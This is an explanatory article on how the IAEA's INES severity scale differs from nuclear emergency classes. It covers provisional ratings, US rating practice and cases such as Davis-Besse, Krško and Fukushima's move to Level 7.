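The IAEA's 24-hour aim applies to events at Level 2 or above and to any others that attract international interest. A day is often too short to find out what happened, so the first rating may have to be provisional.

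The IAEA has changed its advice on choosing a provisional rating. In the user's manual, it expected the provisional level to reflect what had occurred so far if a large release was possible but had not happened. In 2014 it recommended using a best judgement of the final outcome. For a reactor that has just lost all cooling, the older advice might give Level 3 and the newer advice Level 5 or more.

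When the facts are too uncertain for a single level, the IAEA suggests giving a range or a minimum. Its example is the first days at Fukushima, but the reasoning also fits the blackout described earlier. Once a reactor has no cooling, defence in depth gives Level 3. If nobody knows whether the core has melted, the barriers area could give any level from 0 to 5, and an unknown release could give any level up to 7. Officials can then say the event is "at least Level 3" and turn to what people nearby should do. When it is clear that the core has melted, they can say "at least Level 5".

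A rating may change because the accident has got worse or only because analysts have better data, and the IAEA wants officials to say which. It also warns against changing the rating with every new piece of information, because the public may conclude that nobody understands the situation.

New evidence doesn't always change an event's level. In an example from the manual, a powerful cobalt-60 source was discovered missing from a closed hospital, which is a Level 3 event for defence in depth. Searchers found the source a day later, unshielded, on open land. Fifteen people had received significant doses, and one of them lost a finger. Those doses also gave Level 3, so the rating stayed the same.

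The IAEA expects that countries will probably finalize a rating only after the emergency response has ended. Its six-month ideal comes from the practice of countries that use INES extensively.

### How the United States rates events

Since American plants don't have to use INES, NRC staff rate events themselves. The NRC directive *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation*, approved in January 2026, sets out the procedure. Staff consider every event reported to the NRC's operations centre, except medical ones. The office responsible for reactors or for nuclear materials proposes a level to the US national officer, usually within 48 hours. If it needs longer, it sends a provisional rating first.

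The 48 hours begin only when staff have determined that they can share the report, so a US rating may reach the IAEA well after the 24 hours the IAEA hopes for. Minor events can take even longer, because if an event at Level 0 or 1 has attracted international interest, the commissioners who head the NRC get three business days to review the rating before it goes to the IAEA. This delay is awkward because a low rating is most useful while people are still worried.

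### Whether the criteria have changed

The IAEA has been working on a new edition of the manual. In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organisations met to review a draft that took account of the Fukushima accident (IAEA, 2018). The draft aligned its terminology with the agency's safety standards, updated the technical data behind the rating criteria and added a chapter on using INES to communicate with the public. The new data could change details such as the conversion factors, but the IAEA announced no new levels or release boundaries.

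The new edition does not appear to have come out. The NRC still tells its staff to follow the 2008 edition, so the boundaries of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq remain in use.

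## Why neither grading can do the other's work

It would be simpler to have one grading. A country could order evacuations according to the INES level, or it could work out the level from the emergency measures its officials had taken. The argument against both shortcuts has four steps:

1. Protective actions work best before a release or shortly after it begins.
2. The facts that decide an INES level, such as the size of the release and the damage to the fuel, usually emerge only afterwards.
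3. Responders who waited for the level would therefore act too late.
4. A level worked out from the response would measure how cautious officials had been, not how severe the event was.

In its 2014 guidance, the IAEA repeats earlier advice that control room operators cannot predict the start, size or duration of most severe releases. A release may continue for days and contaminate the land in a very complex pattern. The IAEA concludes that dose projection models cannot effectively guide the most urgent protective actions.

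For INES ratings, countries with nuclear power plants are encouraged to develop models that estimate the radioactive release and the damage to the core. Raters can use the results once measurements confirm them, but that usually happens after the situation has stabilised, which can be too late to decide on an evacuation.

Even if raters could assign an INES level immediately, it would leave out much of the information responders need. The IAEA lists weather, population density and the capacity to evacuate among the factors in an emergency decision, and an INES level reflects none of them. For example, a Level 6 release has the same rating whether the wind carries it out to sea or towards a city.

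Working out the INES level from the emergency response is just as unreliable, and the IAEA rules it out in its user's manual. The manual does link the two, describing a Level 5 release from a facility as one likely to result in some protective action. A rater can use the size of a release to judge what measures it would probably need, but can't infer the size from the measures taken, because officials may have evacuated people for a release that never happened.

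### When acting early is worth the cost

As a simple rule, acting early is justified when the probability of harm, multiplied by the harm that acting would avert, exceeds the expense and disruption of acting. The following numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

Suppose a reactor shows signs of trouble that lead to a large release one time in ten. Evacuating in time prevents 500 units of harm if there is a release, but causes 20 units of harm whether or not there is one. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 500 = 50 units, more than the 20 units of harm, so officials should evacuate the area, as they should whenever the probability of a release is above 20 ÷ 500, or 4%.

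The table shows ten such events, one of which leads to a large release. It assumes that officials who wait for the facts can still avert 100 of the 500 units.

| Policy | Harm averted | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate every time, on early signs | 500 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 300 |
| Wait, and evacuate only if the release comes | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Never evacuate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

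Officials who evacuate every time are right to do so, even though nine times in ten the release later gets a low rating. Melted fuel could still put such an event at Level 5, and lost safety systems could put it at Level 3. A critic who judged the declarations by the release ratings would call nine in ten of them false alarms, and might persuade officials to wait next time.

Whether to wait depends largely on how quickly an action loses its value. In this example, waiting would be the better policy if a late evacuation could still avert more than 320 of the 500 units. In its 2024 guidance, the IAEA distinguishes urgent protective actions, which people must usually take within hours to a day, from early ones, which can still be effective after days or weeks. Authorities have time to take measurements before deciding on early actions, such as relocating people from contaminated land. But they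 still need to know where the contamination is, which an INES level does not show.

Nobody in a control room could work out these probabilities during a blackout, so planners have to weigh the risks beforehand, when they choose the emergency action levels (EALs).

The rule also gives a reason to have several emergency classes. Calling in extra staff might cost 1 unit and avert a loss of 100, so it would be worth doing even if the probability of that loss were just over 1%. Planners can therefore set a low threshold for an alert and expect most alerts to come to nothing.

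American records fit this pattern. The NRC at first rated only power reactor events that had led to an alert or a higher class, with occasional exceptions. William Travers, then its executive director for operations, gave the results to the commissioners. Between April 1995 and March 2001 the agency rated 20 events, according to Travers (2001), in *Expanded NRC Participation in the Use of the International Nuclear Event Scale*:

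| INES rating | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Level 3 or above | 0 |
| Level 2 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 4 |
| Level 0 | 8 |
| Outside the scope of the scale | 5 |

Plants had declared an alert or higher in 18 of the 20 events. Between 11 and 13 of those 18 emergencies must therefore have ended at Level 0 or outside the scale. Staff may still have been right to declare them, since an alert does little harm. The figures also can't show how often a general emergency would lead to a large release, because US plants have not declared one since the present criteria took effect.

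### INES also looks ahead

The contrast between an early grading and a late one is too simple. Under defence in depth, INES raters count potential consequences as well as actual ones. A prompt provisional rating is also a forecast, because it is based on the best judgement of the final outcome. Since that rating is available so soon, it is unclear why officials shouldn't act on it.

One reason is that an evacuation can be justified even when a large release is unlikely. In the illustration, the chance of a large release is 10%, and officials should evacuate at any probability above 4%. But a provisional rating would be low for the release, because it would be based on the most likely outcome, that no large release will happen. The same evidence would support both a low rating and an evacuation even if the rating were instant and the forecast as good as anyone could make it.

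The two tasks also call for different attitudes to error. Specialists who forecast for emergency responders deliberately make cautious assumptions. For INES, the IAEA warns that models of a release often include a high degree of caution, and it wants raters to avoid being too cautious. It considers raising or lowering a provisional rating harmful to public trust. A rater who overestimated nine times in ten would mislead the public, although an emergency planner can accept that error rate.

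Responders cannot tell what to do from an INES level, even when it takes potential consequences into account. Level 3 covers a reactor that has just lost all cooling, a past month in which none of a plant's backup generators would have started, and a powerful radioactive source missing from a closed hospital. The first may require people nearby to leave at once, the second requires repairs, and the third requires a search. The danger may also have passed by the time raters work out how close an event came to an accident.

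An INES rating does not oblige anyone to act. The IAEA says its system for sharing ratings is "not a formal reporting system". Its 2014 guidance says it is good practice for the actions required after an event not to depend on the rating. Governments exchange urgent warnings through a restricted IAEA website, while the public site that carries INES ratings is not meant for issuing warnings or starting a response.

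There is a practical reason to keep evacuation orders separate from INES levels. The IAEA warns that companies that measure performance by INES levels may waste time arguing over minor events. If a level also triggered an evacuation order, people would have a much stronger reason to argue about it, at the moment when delay would do the most harm.

### An attempt to line up the levels

The NRC's staff doubted at first that the United States should use two systems. After a trial period, they found that using both did not appear to cause confusion, and Travers estimated the work of rating at about ten staff hours a year. But no severe accident occurred during the trial, so it did not test how a frightened public would understand the two systems.

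In July 2002 the industry's trade body, NEI, met NRC staff to discuss INES. It proposed new criteria for damaged fuel, modelled on the emergency classes, according to NRC's *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale* (2002). NEI wanted to measure how much radioactive material had escaped from the gap between the fuel pellets and their cladding:

| INES level | NEI's proposed criterion for a power reactor | US class it was meant to match |
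|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 20% of the material in the gap reaches the coolant and then the containment | General emergency |
| 4 | More than a few per cent reaches the coolant and then the containment | Site area emergency |
| 3 | More than a few per cent reaches the coolant | Alert |

NEI reasonably complained that the existing criteria were unclear or too strict, and feared that a minor cladding failure could get an alarming rating. It also argued that whether the fuel had melted was irrelevant in the short term, and that finding out could expose workers to unnecessary radiation.

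This reasoning is sound for an emergency. If a large amount of radioactive material is loose in the containment, officials should protect the public whether the material came from burst cladding or melted pellets. NEI justified its Level 5 criterion by arguing that the material could have severe consequences if it escaped, so it was prudent to treat the containment as if it might fail.

Whether the core melted, however, matters a great deal for a severity rating. NEI's proposal could have put a reactor with widespread cladding failures but no melting at the same level as Three Mile Island. The 2008 edition of the manual kept criteria based on melted fuel and on the share of the core's radioactive material that escapes from the fuel. NEI's wish for measurable signs was easier to meet, because operators and regulators can agree on them in advance.

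NEI told the NRC that an event at INES Level 2 or 3 might not meet any US emergency action level. NEI also predicted in its slides that getting the INES rating right "will not be high priority" during an actual release.

### Four events compared

The table shows how much a real event's two grades can differ. The emergency classes for the first two events are those the IAEA's 2024 criteria would give.

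| Event | Emergency class | INES level |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | General emergency | 5 |
| Indian Point 2, 2000 | At least a facility emergency | 0 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | None | 3 |
| Krško, 2008 | Unusual event | 0 (provisional) |

Both grades for Three Mile Island are retrospective, since neither scheme existed at the time. The accident matches the manual's example of a stuck relief valve. It would be a general emergency under the IAEA criteria because the fuel cladding and the coolant system were both breached. Yet the highest possible off-site dose, 0.8 millisieverts, was less than a hundredth of the IAEA's suggested criterion for urgent protective actions.

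In hindsight, an evacuation would have averted very little radiation dose. A general emergency would still have been the right declaration, because the containment was the last barrier and nobody could be sure it would hold. Level 5 is also right, because it reflects the damage to the core, but neither grade shows how small the doses were.

On 15 February 2000, a steam generator tube ruptured at Indian Point 2, a reactor in New York. The generator's thin tubes carry hot water from the reactor, which boils a separate supply of water outside them. A rupture therefore breaches the reactor coolant system, which calls for at least a facility emergency under the IAEA criteria. Travers gives the event's INES rating as Level 0.

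On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized cavity in the steel head that closes the top of the reactor vessel, according to NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Boric acid had eaten away the steel. NRC's *Significant Metal Loss in Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) describes a hole 10 to 13 centimetres across that went through about 15 centimetres of steel and stopped at a stainless steel lining no more than a centimetre thick.

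That lining alone had held back the full pressure of the coolant at that spot while the reactor was running. The NRC acknowledges that the vessel head could have ruptured and caused a major public safety event. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the discovery the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

Even so, the NRC's notice of 15 March and its later update, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* (2002), both mark the emergency class as "Not Applicable". The reactor had been shut down since 16 February, so nobody needed protection by the time workers found the hole. The NRC rated the event Level 3 and sent the rating information to the IAEA on 2 April, going by the date of its *Letter to Dominique Delattre, IAEA, dtd 04/02/02* (2002). The four weeks between the discovery and the letter did no harm, because no decision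 about evacuation depended on the rating.

The case also shows that staff cannot use emergency classes to respond to a danger that nobody has noticed. Staff at the plant did not declare an emergency while the acid was eating into the steel because they did not know about the cavity. If they had found it while the reactor was running, the IAEA's scheme might have called for a facility emergency, since its EALs also cover barriers that staff expect to fail. A retrospective rating can still bring public attention to a danger that staff missed at the time.

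The NRC's older policy could have prevented even that. Until 2002, when it began to consider all reported events, the agency used the emergency class to decide which events to rate. Davis-Besse had no class, so a few months earlier it would have gone unrated unless the NRC had made an exception. Yet it was rated higher than any event on Travers's list. As of August, the only other event the NRC had reported to the IAEA in 2002 was a Level 2 fault at the Point Beach plant that could have disabled its auxiliary feedwater, a backup water supply for the steam generators.

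At 3:07 pm on 4 June 2008, operators at Krško, Slovenia's only nuclear power plant, noticed a coolant leak. The leak grew beyond the limit at which the plant's rules require a shutdown, and they declared an unusual event at 3:56 pm, according to *Information on unusual event* (2008) by NEK, the company that runs the plant. The leak settled at about three cubic metres an hour. Staff shut the reactor down that evening and traced the leak to a valve on a narrow pipe used for measuring temperature. They ended the unusual event at 12:40 pm the next day. No radioactive material escaped into the environment.

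By then the event was news across Europe. DW's *EU Issues Alert After Incident at Slovenian Nuclear Plant* (2008) reported that Slovenia's nuclear regulator had passed the information to the European Community's system for urgent radiological warnings, and that the European Commission had sent an alert to the whole bloc. World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* treats the activation of the system as a mistake, but Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, told reporters that the alarm system had worked even if this event did not need it. The countries next to Slovenia complained that they had received a notice describing the event as a test, according to DW.

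The two gradings agreed at Krško. Slovenia had declared the lowest of its four emergency levels, and the event was provisionally rated Level 0 by the following day, according to *Provisional Level 0 INES Rating For Incident At Slovenia’s Krsko* (Dalton, 2008). The alarm arose because officials sent news of a minor event through a channel that people associate with major ones. An emergency class can guide officials who know the scheme, but it does little to reassure people in other countries who have heard only of a nuclear alert. A prompt Level 0 rating is useful to them, but at Krško the alert reached them first.

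### Attacks on nuclear sites

The IAEA applies its emergency classes to any emergency at a nuclear power plant, whatever the cause. Even the threat of an air attack on the plant's vital area is enough for a general emergency. Staff declare an alert if approaching attackers force them to leave the control room, and a facility emergency if they also can't reach or operate the backup control room.

INES covers only the safety of civilian activities. The IAEA excludes military uses, security-related events and malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation. An event that involves theft can still be rated, however. The accident with the caesium source taken from an abandoned clinic is at Level 5. If the two people who took the source had deliberately poisoned others with it, the event would have had no INES level, even with the same number of deaths.

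Suppose a missile destroyed a nuclear reactor's cooling systems and the damaged core released the equivalent of 60,000 TBq of iodine-131. Under the INES manual, an accidental release of that size would be rated Level 7, but the attack would get no level, although people downwind would face the same danger. A government that used INES levels to order evacuations would therefore have no level to act on, whereas plant staff could declare a general emergency as soon as they learned that the missile was coming.

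This exclusion only concerns what INES covers, so the IAEA could change it without changing how raters convert a release into a level. Even if INES covered attacks, it would be no use for ordering an evacuation, for the same reasons as in an accident. Under the present rules, officials have to explain how serious an attack was without a level, for instance by giving the size of the release and the expected doses.

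## How Fukushima's rating moved to Level 7

Within a month, NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, raised its INES rating of the Fukushima Daiichi accident from Level 3 to Level 4, then to Level 5 and finally to Level 7. The government introduced emergency measures much faster. The table shows both timelines in Japanese time.

| Date in 2011 | Emergency measures | INES rating of Fukushima Daiichi |
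|---|---|---|
| 11 March | TEPCO declares a first-level emergency at 3:42 pm; the government declares a nuclear emergency at 7:03 pm | None |
| 12 March | By 2 am, orders to leave within 3 km and to stay indoors within 10 km; at 6:25 pm, an order to leave within 20 km | Level 3 at 12:30 am; Level 4 for Unit 1 that night |
| 15 March | At 11 am, the government asks people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors | Still Level 4 |
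| 18 March | The 20 km and 30 km zones remain in force | Level 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3; Level 3 for Unit 4 |
| 11 April | The government announces new evacuation areas beyond 20 km | No change |
| 12 April | No new order | Level 7 for Units 1, 2 and 3 together; Unit 4 stays at Level 3 |

The plant's manager faxed his first emergency warning to off-site officials at 4:00 pm on 11 March, according to an IAEA translation of the fax. This was 18 minutes after TEPCO's declaration. The 20 km evacuation order affected about 180,000 people, according to a timeline in the NRC's records.

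Before the rating rose above Level 4, "accident with local consequences", the government had told everyone within 30 kilometres of the plant to leave or stay indoors. A resident 25 kilometres away who relied on that description would have seen little reason to stay inside.

### From Level 3 to Level 5

NISA chose Level 3 about ten hours after the earthquake, according to Kobori's article in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, *Fukushima crisis initially categorized as 'incident,' not accident*. The Laka Foundation's *Effect to the Nuclear Facilities from the earthquake on east area*, an entry in a Dutch archive on nuclear power, contains the text of Japan's first INES report. The report mentions the situation at 2 am on 12 March, so Japan probably sent it after that.

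Japanese officials wrote in the report that radiation readings at the plant's monitoring posts had not changed. They also wrote that Units 1 and 2 were in a "nuclear emergency situation", the more serious of the two steps in Japanese law. Pressure in a containment vessel, they wrote, might have reached 600 kilopascals, against a design pressure of 400. In the same report, they rated the event a "serious incident" on the INES scale.

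Both grades were defensible at that hour. Nobody had confirmed a release, and Level 3 is the highest rating for weakened defence in depth alone. Under the IAEA's user's manual at the time, countries were also supposed to rate what had already happened, not what might follow. Kenji Sumita, an emeritus professor of nuclear engineering at Osaka University, told Kobori that the assessment looked faulty in hindsight, though he admitted that rating such a fast-changing situation was difficult.

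The accident soon became more serious than Level 3. At about 3 am officials announced that they would vent radioactive steam from one of the reactors, and by 6 am radiation in the control rooms was about 1,000 times the normal level. Later that day, hydrogen exploded in the building around Unit 1.

Japan then reported Level 4 to the IAEA because radioactivity at the site boundary had exceeded the legal limit. *Radiation Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4* (Dalton, 2011) states that the Japanese authorities gave no radiation measurements in that report. Merrifield dates the rating to 13 March, but the IAEA had already mentioned it in its 12 March bulletin.

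The Level 4 rating lasted six days, which included the worst of the release. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, still listed Level 4 in its *Status of nuclear power plants in Fukushima as of 10:30 March 15*. The sheet also gave a reading of 8,217 microsieverts an hour at the edge of the site. At that rate, a person would receive 1 millisievert, the usual annual limit for the public, in about seven minutes.

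On 18 March the regulator set out its reasoning in the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency's *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS and Fukushima Dai-ni* (2011). It rated each reactor in the three INES areas:

| Reactors | People and the environment | Barriers | Defence in depth | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daiichi 1, 2 and 3 | To be determined | 5 | 3 | (5) |
| Daiichi 4 | To be determined | To be determined | 3 | (3) |
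| Daini 1, 2 and 4 | – | – | 3 | 3 |

NISA put brackets around the ratings for Daiichi but not those for Daini, the neighbouring plant, where staff had repaired the pumps that carried heat to the sea and brought the reactors to a safe cold shutdown.

The Level 5 ratings depended only on damage to the fuel, which NISA had to infer because nobody could see it. The Laka Foundation's *Abnormal rise of radioactive dosage value at site boundary (INES Level 4)* explains how NISA did this for Unit 1. The radiation at the site boundary suggested that less than a few per cent of the core's radioactive material had escaped from the fuel. But radiation was high in the suppression chamber, the part of the containment where water condenses steam, and there had been enough hydrogen to damage the reactor building. NISA therefore concluded that more than a few per cent had escaped, though it could not make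 a detailed estimate because some instruments had failed. The Laka Foundation's *The core damage by loss of all cooling function* uses the same reasoning for Unit 2.

NISA had not yet rated the release under the people and environment area, the only area that allows a rating above Level 5. Its table showed that the rating might still rise, but a single number was easier to report. Kyodo News' *Japan raises accident severity level to 5 in nuclear crisis* (2011) called the evaluation provisional in its text but not in its headline.

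### Higher ratings from abroad

Experts in other countries had already suggested higher levels. On 14 March, André-Claude Lacoste, president of France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, said the agency believed the accident was at least Level 5 and perhaps Level 6 (The Jerusalem Post, *French nuclear agency rates Japan accident 5 or 6*). A day later he was sure it was Level 6 (The Jerusalem Post, *French nuclear agency now rates Japan accident at 6*).

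ASN had changed its view because the containment of Unit 2 had deteriorated and a fire had broken out near Unit 4's used-fuel pool, according to *Fukushima après le séisme et le tsunami*, an article in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors.

Lacoste later recalled in an issue of the authority's own history series (ASN, 2023) that he declared Level 6 "immediately", while Japan was still at Level 3 or 4, and that his foreign colleagues considered his assessment authoritative. The press reports show that he was a little less certain at first, but still well ahead of NISA.

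The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, also argued for Level 6. In *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, Albright and Walrond objected to NISA's 18 March ratings because the reactors together posed a single hazard to the public. They also noted that radiation monitors at the site had been out of action or in short supply in the first days, so the release might be larger than people assumed.

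They also counted the extent of the protective measures as evidence for a higher level, which the IAEA's rules for the scale do not allow. They wanted an accurate rating so that the public would have time to take precautions. But the government had already ordered evacuation and sheltering by then, and a Level 6 rating would not have included instructions on where to go.

ASN and the think tank both rated the accident Level 6 without giving an estimate of the release, although that level depends only on the release's size. ASN based its rating on damaged equipment and a fire. Both ratings were one level too low, but closer than Japan's.

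### The calculation behind Level 7

NISA's estimate of the release began with the reactors. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a public technical body, analysed their condition, and NISA used the results to calculate how much radioactive material had escaped into the air. It then converted the caesium to its iodine-131 equivalent with the manual's factor of 40:

- Iodine-131: 130,000 TBq
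- Caesium-137: 6,100 × 40 = 244,000 TBq
- Total: 374,000 TBq, which NISA reported as 370,000 TBq

The total is about seven times the suggested Level 7 boundary of 50,000 TBq. Either isotope alone would have exceeded the boundary. NISA counted only these two, and including others could only have raised the total.

The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a separate government body, made its own estimate by working backwards from radiation measurements in the environment. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), published both sets of figures in English beside those for Chernobyl. The table gives them in TBq:

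| | NISA | NSC | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137 as iodine-131 equivalent | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total iodine-131 equivalent | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

The NSC's total is 70% higher than NISA's, although its iodine figure is only about 15% higher. Almost all of the gap comes from caesium. The NSC estimated about 5,900 TBq more caesium than NISA did, which becomes 236,000 TBq when multiplied by the factor of 40. The extra iodine adds only 20,000 TBq.

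The two methods can go wrong in different ways. NISA's depended on assumptions about reactors whose instruments had partly failed, while the NSC's depended on measurements, which could detect only the material that reached monitored places. Both totals were far above the Level 7 boundary, so the level was much more certain than the size of the release.

Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) reported the two estimates as a range, along with NISA's statement that the release was about 10% of Chernobyl's. By the ministry's figures, the release was 7% of Chernobyl's using NISA's estimate and 12% using the NSC's. The ministry's total for Chernobyl is slightly lower than the 5.4 million TBq in the INES manual because it leaves out strontium.

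### Three reactors counted as one event

NISA also stopped rating the reactors separately. In March it had rated Units 1, 2 and 3 at Level 5 each, but on 12 April it treated them as a single event and used their total release, according to the IAEA. Someone who heard about both changes at once could suspect that the accident had reached Level 7 only because officials had combined three smaller ones.

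Given NISA's total, at least one of the three reactors would have been at Level 7 by itself. If the three had contributed equally, each would have released about 125,000 TBq of iodine-131 equivalent, two and a half times the Level 7 boundary. If they had contributed unequally, at least one would have released more than that.

Combining the reactors would not have raised the rating without the new release estimate, because one badly melted core rates Level 5 under the criterion for barriers, and three together still rate Level 5. Combining them mainly gave the public a single rating for the whole disaster.

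When Fukushima's rating moved to Level 7, Unit 4 kept its separate Level 3 rating because its reactor had been shut down for inspection and the problem was the loss of cooling in its fuel pool. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that Level 3 still applied to "units 4 and 5", although the IAEA had mentioned only Unit 4. The magazine also reported that a chart from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum had moved Unit 4 to the higher level.

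The older ratings remained on record. According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011), Japan had made eight INES entries for the Daiichi and Daini plants in March, three at Level 5 and five at Level 3, and the Level 7 rating was the ninth. In the Laka Foundation's archive, the entry for Unit 1 still has "INES Level 4" in its title but lists the rating as Level 5. A reader can therefore find Unit 1 at Level 3, 4, 5 or 7, depending on the entry.

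### What officials had to deny

The Level 7 announcement came on 12 April, a day after an earthquake of magnitude 6.6 struck Fukushima prefecture. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and stopped the pumps injecting water into Units 1, 2 and 3 for 50 minutes. The government also announced its new evacuation areas on 11 April. After these events, people could easily have taken the new rating for the next piece of bad news.

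The three events had separate causes. The government chose the new evacuation areas because people there might receive more than 20 millisieverts over the following year. The areas included the village of Iitate, where the wind had left much more contamination than in most places as far from the plant. Officials needed measurements on the ground to find these areas, and a rating for the whole accident could not have helped them. They planned to move people out over about a month. The earthquake did not change the readings at the plant's radiation monitors.

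Most of the release had also ended long before the new assessment, which relied largely on computer models that showed heavy emissions between 14 and 16 March, according to the Star Tribune. So the accident had probably already released enough radioactive material for Level 7 when NISA rated it Level 5 on 18 March.

Journalists did not always make this clear. World Nuclear News opened its article by attributing the higher rating to "the ongoing radiological release", which suggests that conditions at the plant were getting worse. Further down, it explained that the most serious release had happened around 15 March and that releases had generally fallen since.

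Ten days later, the consul general of Japan in Atlanta wrote in *INES Scale Reassessment of the Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power* (2011) that the new level did not mean the situation had worsened. He wrote that radiation in Tokyo had never been high enough to affect health, and quoted the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, which considered it unnecessary to screen travellers from Japan for radiation.

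The comparison with Chernobyl was harder to correct because the two accidents were both rated Level 7. The consul general listed three differences. The reactor at Chernobyl had exploded, whereas those at Fukushima had shut down automatically. Far less radioactive material had escaped from Fukushima. Nobody there had died from radiation, and residents near the plant had no health problems from it.

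The IAEA's wording made this task harder. In its first bulletin on the new rating, it described Level 7 as a release with "widespread health and environmental effects". That afternoon it gave the manual's technical definition, which concerns only the size of the release. Someone who read only the first bulletin would have had good reason to doubt the statements that nobody was ill from radiation.

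Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, thought Level 7 might be too high. He pointed out that Chernobyl had released ten times as much radioactivity and spread it over a much larger area, and that the Soviet authorities had been slow to evacuate people and keep them from eating contaminated food. These are good reasons to regard Chernobyl as the worse accident, but they don't show that NISA misapplied the scale, because Level 7 has no upper limit and does not depend on how well a government protects its people.

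### Whether NISA could have acted sooner

The nearly month-long wait led people to ask whether officials had held back information to avoid alarming the public. An editorial published by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center said that NSC members had reportedly told Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano in late March that they believed the accident was a Level 7. Merrifield also thought officials should have raised the rating a week or two earlier.

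If the report about Edano is correct, the government could have announced at least a provisional Level 7 about two weeks sooner. It would not have needed precise figures, because an early estimate of only a fifth of NISA's eventual total would still have given Level 7. NISA may still have wanted an analysis it could defend, given how much attention Level 7 would attract.

The editorial also blamed a lack of foresight for the sudden expansion of the evacuation area and for leaving people indoors for weeks. Those were emergency response decisions, and officials could have corrected them as soon as they had the radiation measurements, whatever INES level they had announced. The late rating damaged trust, but residents of Iitate stayed on contaminated land for longer because officials were slow to decide what to do there.

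The Level 7 rating may never have become final. NISA's committee of specialists was to settle it only after measures to prevent a similar accident had been confirmed. Japan's Ministry of the Environment still calls the rating provisional in a chart that dates from 2017 or later, since it includes an accident from that year.

### What the IAEA advised afterwards

In 2014 the IAEA published guidance on rating severe accidents that are still developing. Its advice to give a range of levels or a minimum level was based on the first days at Fukushima, when raters could know only that the accident lay between Levels 3 and 7.

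The IAEA wants raters to consider all three areas, including those they know least about. NISA based its early ratings mainly on what it could establish, so it had to announce a higher level after each new discovery.

If the guidance had existed in 2011, NISA could have said "at least Level 3" on 12 March and "at least Level 5" once it was clear that the cores had melted. The later Level 7 rating would then have narrowed these statements without contradicting them. NISA would have had little reason to announce Level 4, since the IAEA now considers Level 5 more likely than Level 4 when cooling has failed widely.

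The IAEA also drafted an answer for officials who have to explain why they have no rating yet. The answer describes how the plant's batteries ran out within hours, leaving staff without instrument readings. Losing these readings is a good reason to wait before rating an accident, but not before declaring an emergency class, because under the IAEA's scheme the loss of instruments is itself a reason to declare a facility emergency.

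However, a worried listener who hears "at least Level 3" may remember only the number, and the label for that level, "serious incident", sounds mild when the government is evacuating a town. The IAEA recognises part of this problem. If officials have announced a "major event", it does not want them to guess a rating or give one that does not fit that description. It suggests they say that they need more information and concentrate on the state of the plant and what people should do.

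If officials say nothing about the rating, someone else may supply one. The IAEA therefore recommends regular statements even when there is no news, and wants officials to agree on how to approve a rating before any accident happens. It warns that delaying a rating while they argue about whether to publish it will encourage rumours.

The IAEA asks other countries not to second-guess a rating. It suggests their regulators reply that the organisations managing the accident are rightly concentrating on the people affected and will announce a rating when they can.

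ASN's Level 6 rating is a difficult case for this advice. The rating was partly a guess and added to the confusion by giving the public two competing numbers, but on 15 March it was closer to the truth than Level 4. If ASN had used the model reply, the public would have heard only the less accurate rating. A foreign regulator could avoid this problem by explaining what damage it believes has occurred and what that means for its own citizens, without giving an INES level.

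The IAEA also wants officials to explain any change to a rating. Fukushima's rating rose to Level 7 because officials had better information about a release that had mostly happened weeks before.

Under the IAEA's rule for sites with several reactors, NISA correctly rated the reactors separately on 18 March, when it was assessing damaged fuel, and together on 12 April, when it was assessing the release. Officials should announce the overall rating first, and can use the individual ratings later to show how badly each unit was damaged. Daini counts as a separate event because it is a separate site.

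### The tank leak of August 2013

Two years later, the rating of a much smaller event at Fukushima Daiichi caused some of the same problems. On 19 August 2013, TEPCO found water inside and outside the barrier around a storage tank. About 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water had leaked from the tank.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA, rated the leak Level 1 on 20 August, according to *TEPCO reports radioactive water leakage at Fukushima plant* (NS Energy, 2013). The next day, the NRA raised it to a provisional Level 3. *Japan NRA Revises Classification Of Water Tank Leak To INES Level 3* (Mitev, 2013) reported that TEPCO had supplied new information. The water contained 80 million becquerels of beta radioactivity per litre, so 300 tonnes would have held about 24 TBq.

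The NRA was not sure it could rely on these figures. Commissioner Toyoshi Fuketa said he wondered whether it should judge the leak from TEPCO's data at all. The agency still confirmed Level 3 on 28 August, according to *NRA formally raises Fukushima water leak to INES Level 3 incident*. The IAEA acknowledged that the NRA had formally posted the rating on its restricted website.

Japan had meanwhile asked the IAEA whether INES was suitable for tanks that TEPCO had built only because of the accident, and whether the leak was already part of the Level 7 event. Drawing on advice from its INES committee, the IAEA replied in its *Draft of points for answer to the Permanent Mission of Japan* (2013) that Japan could apply the scale because the tanks were under regulatory control and had to meet safety requirements. It added that Japan could treat the leak as separate from the accident because the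 leak came from a new installation.

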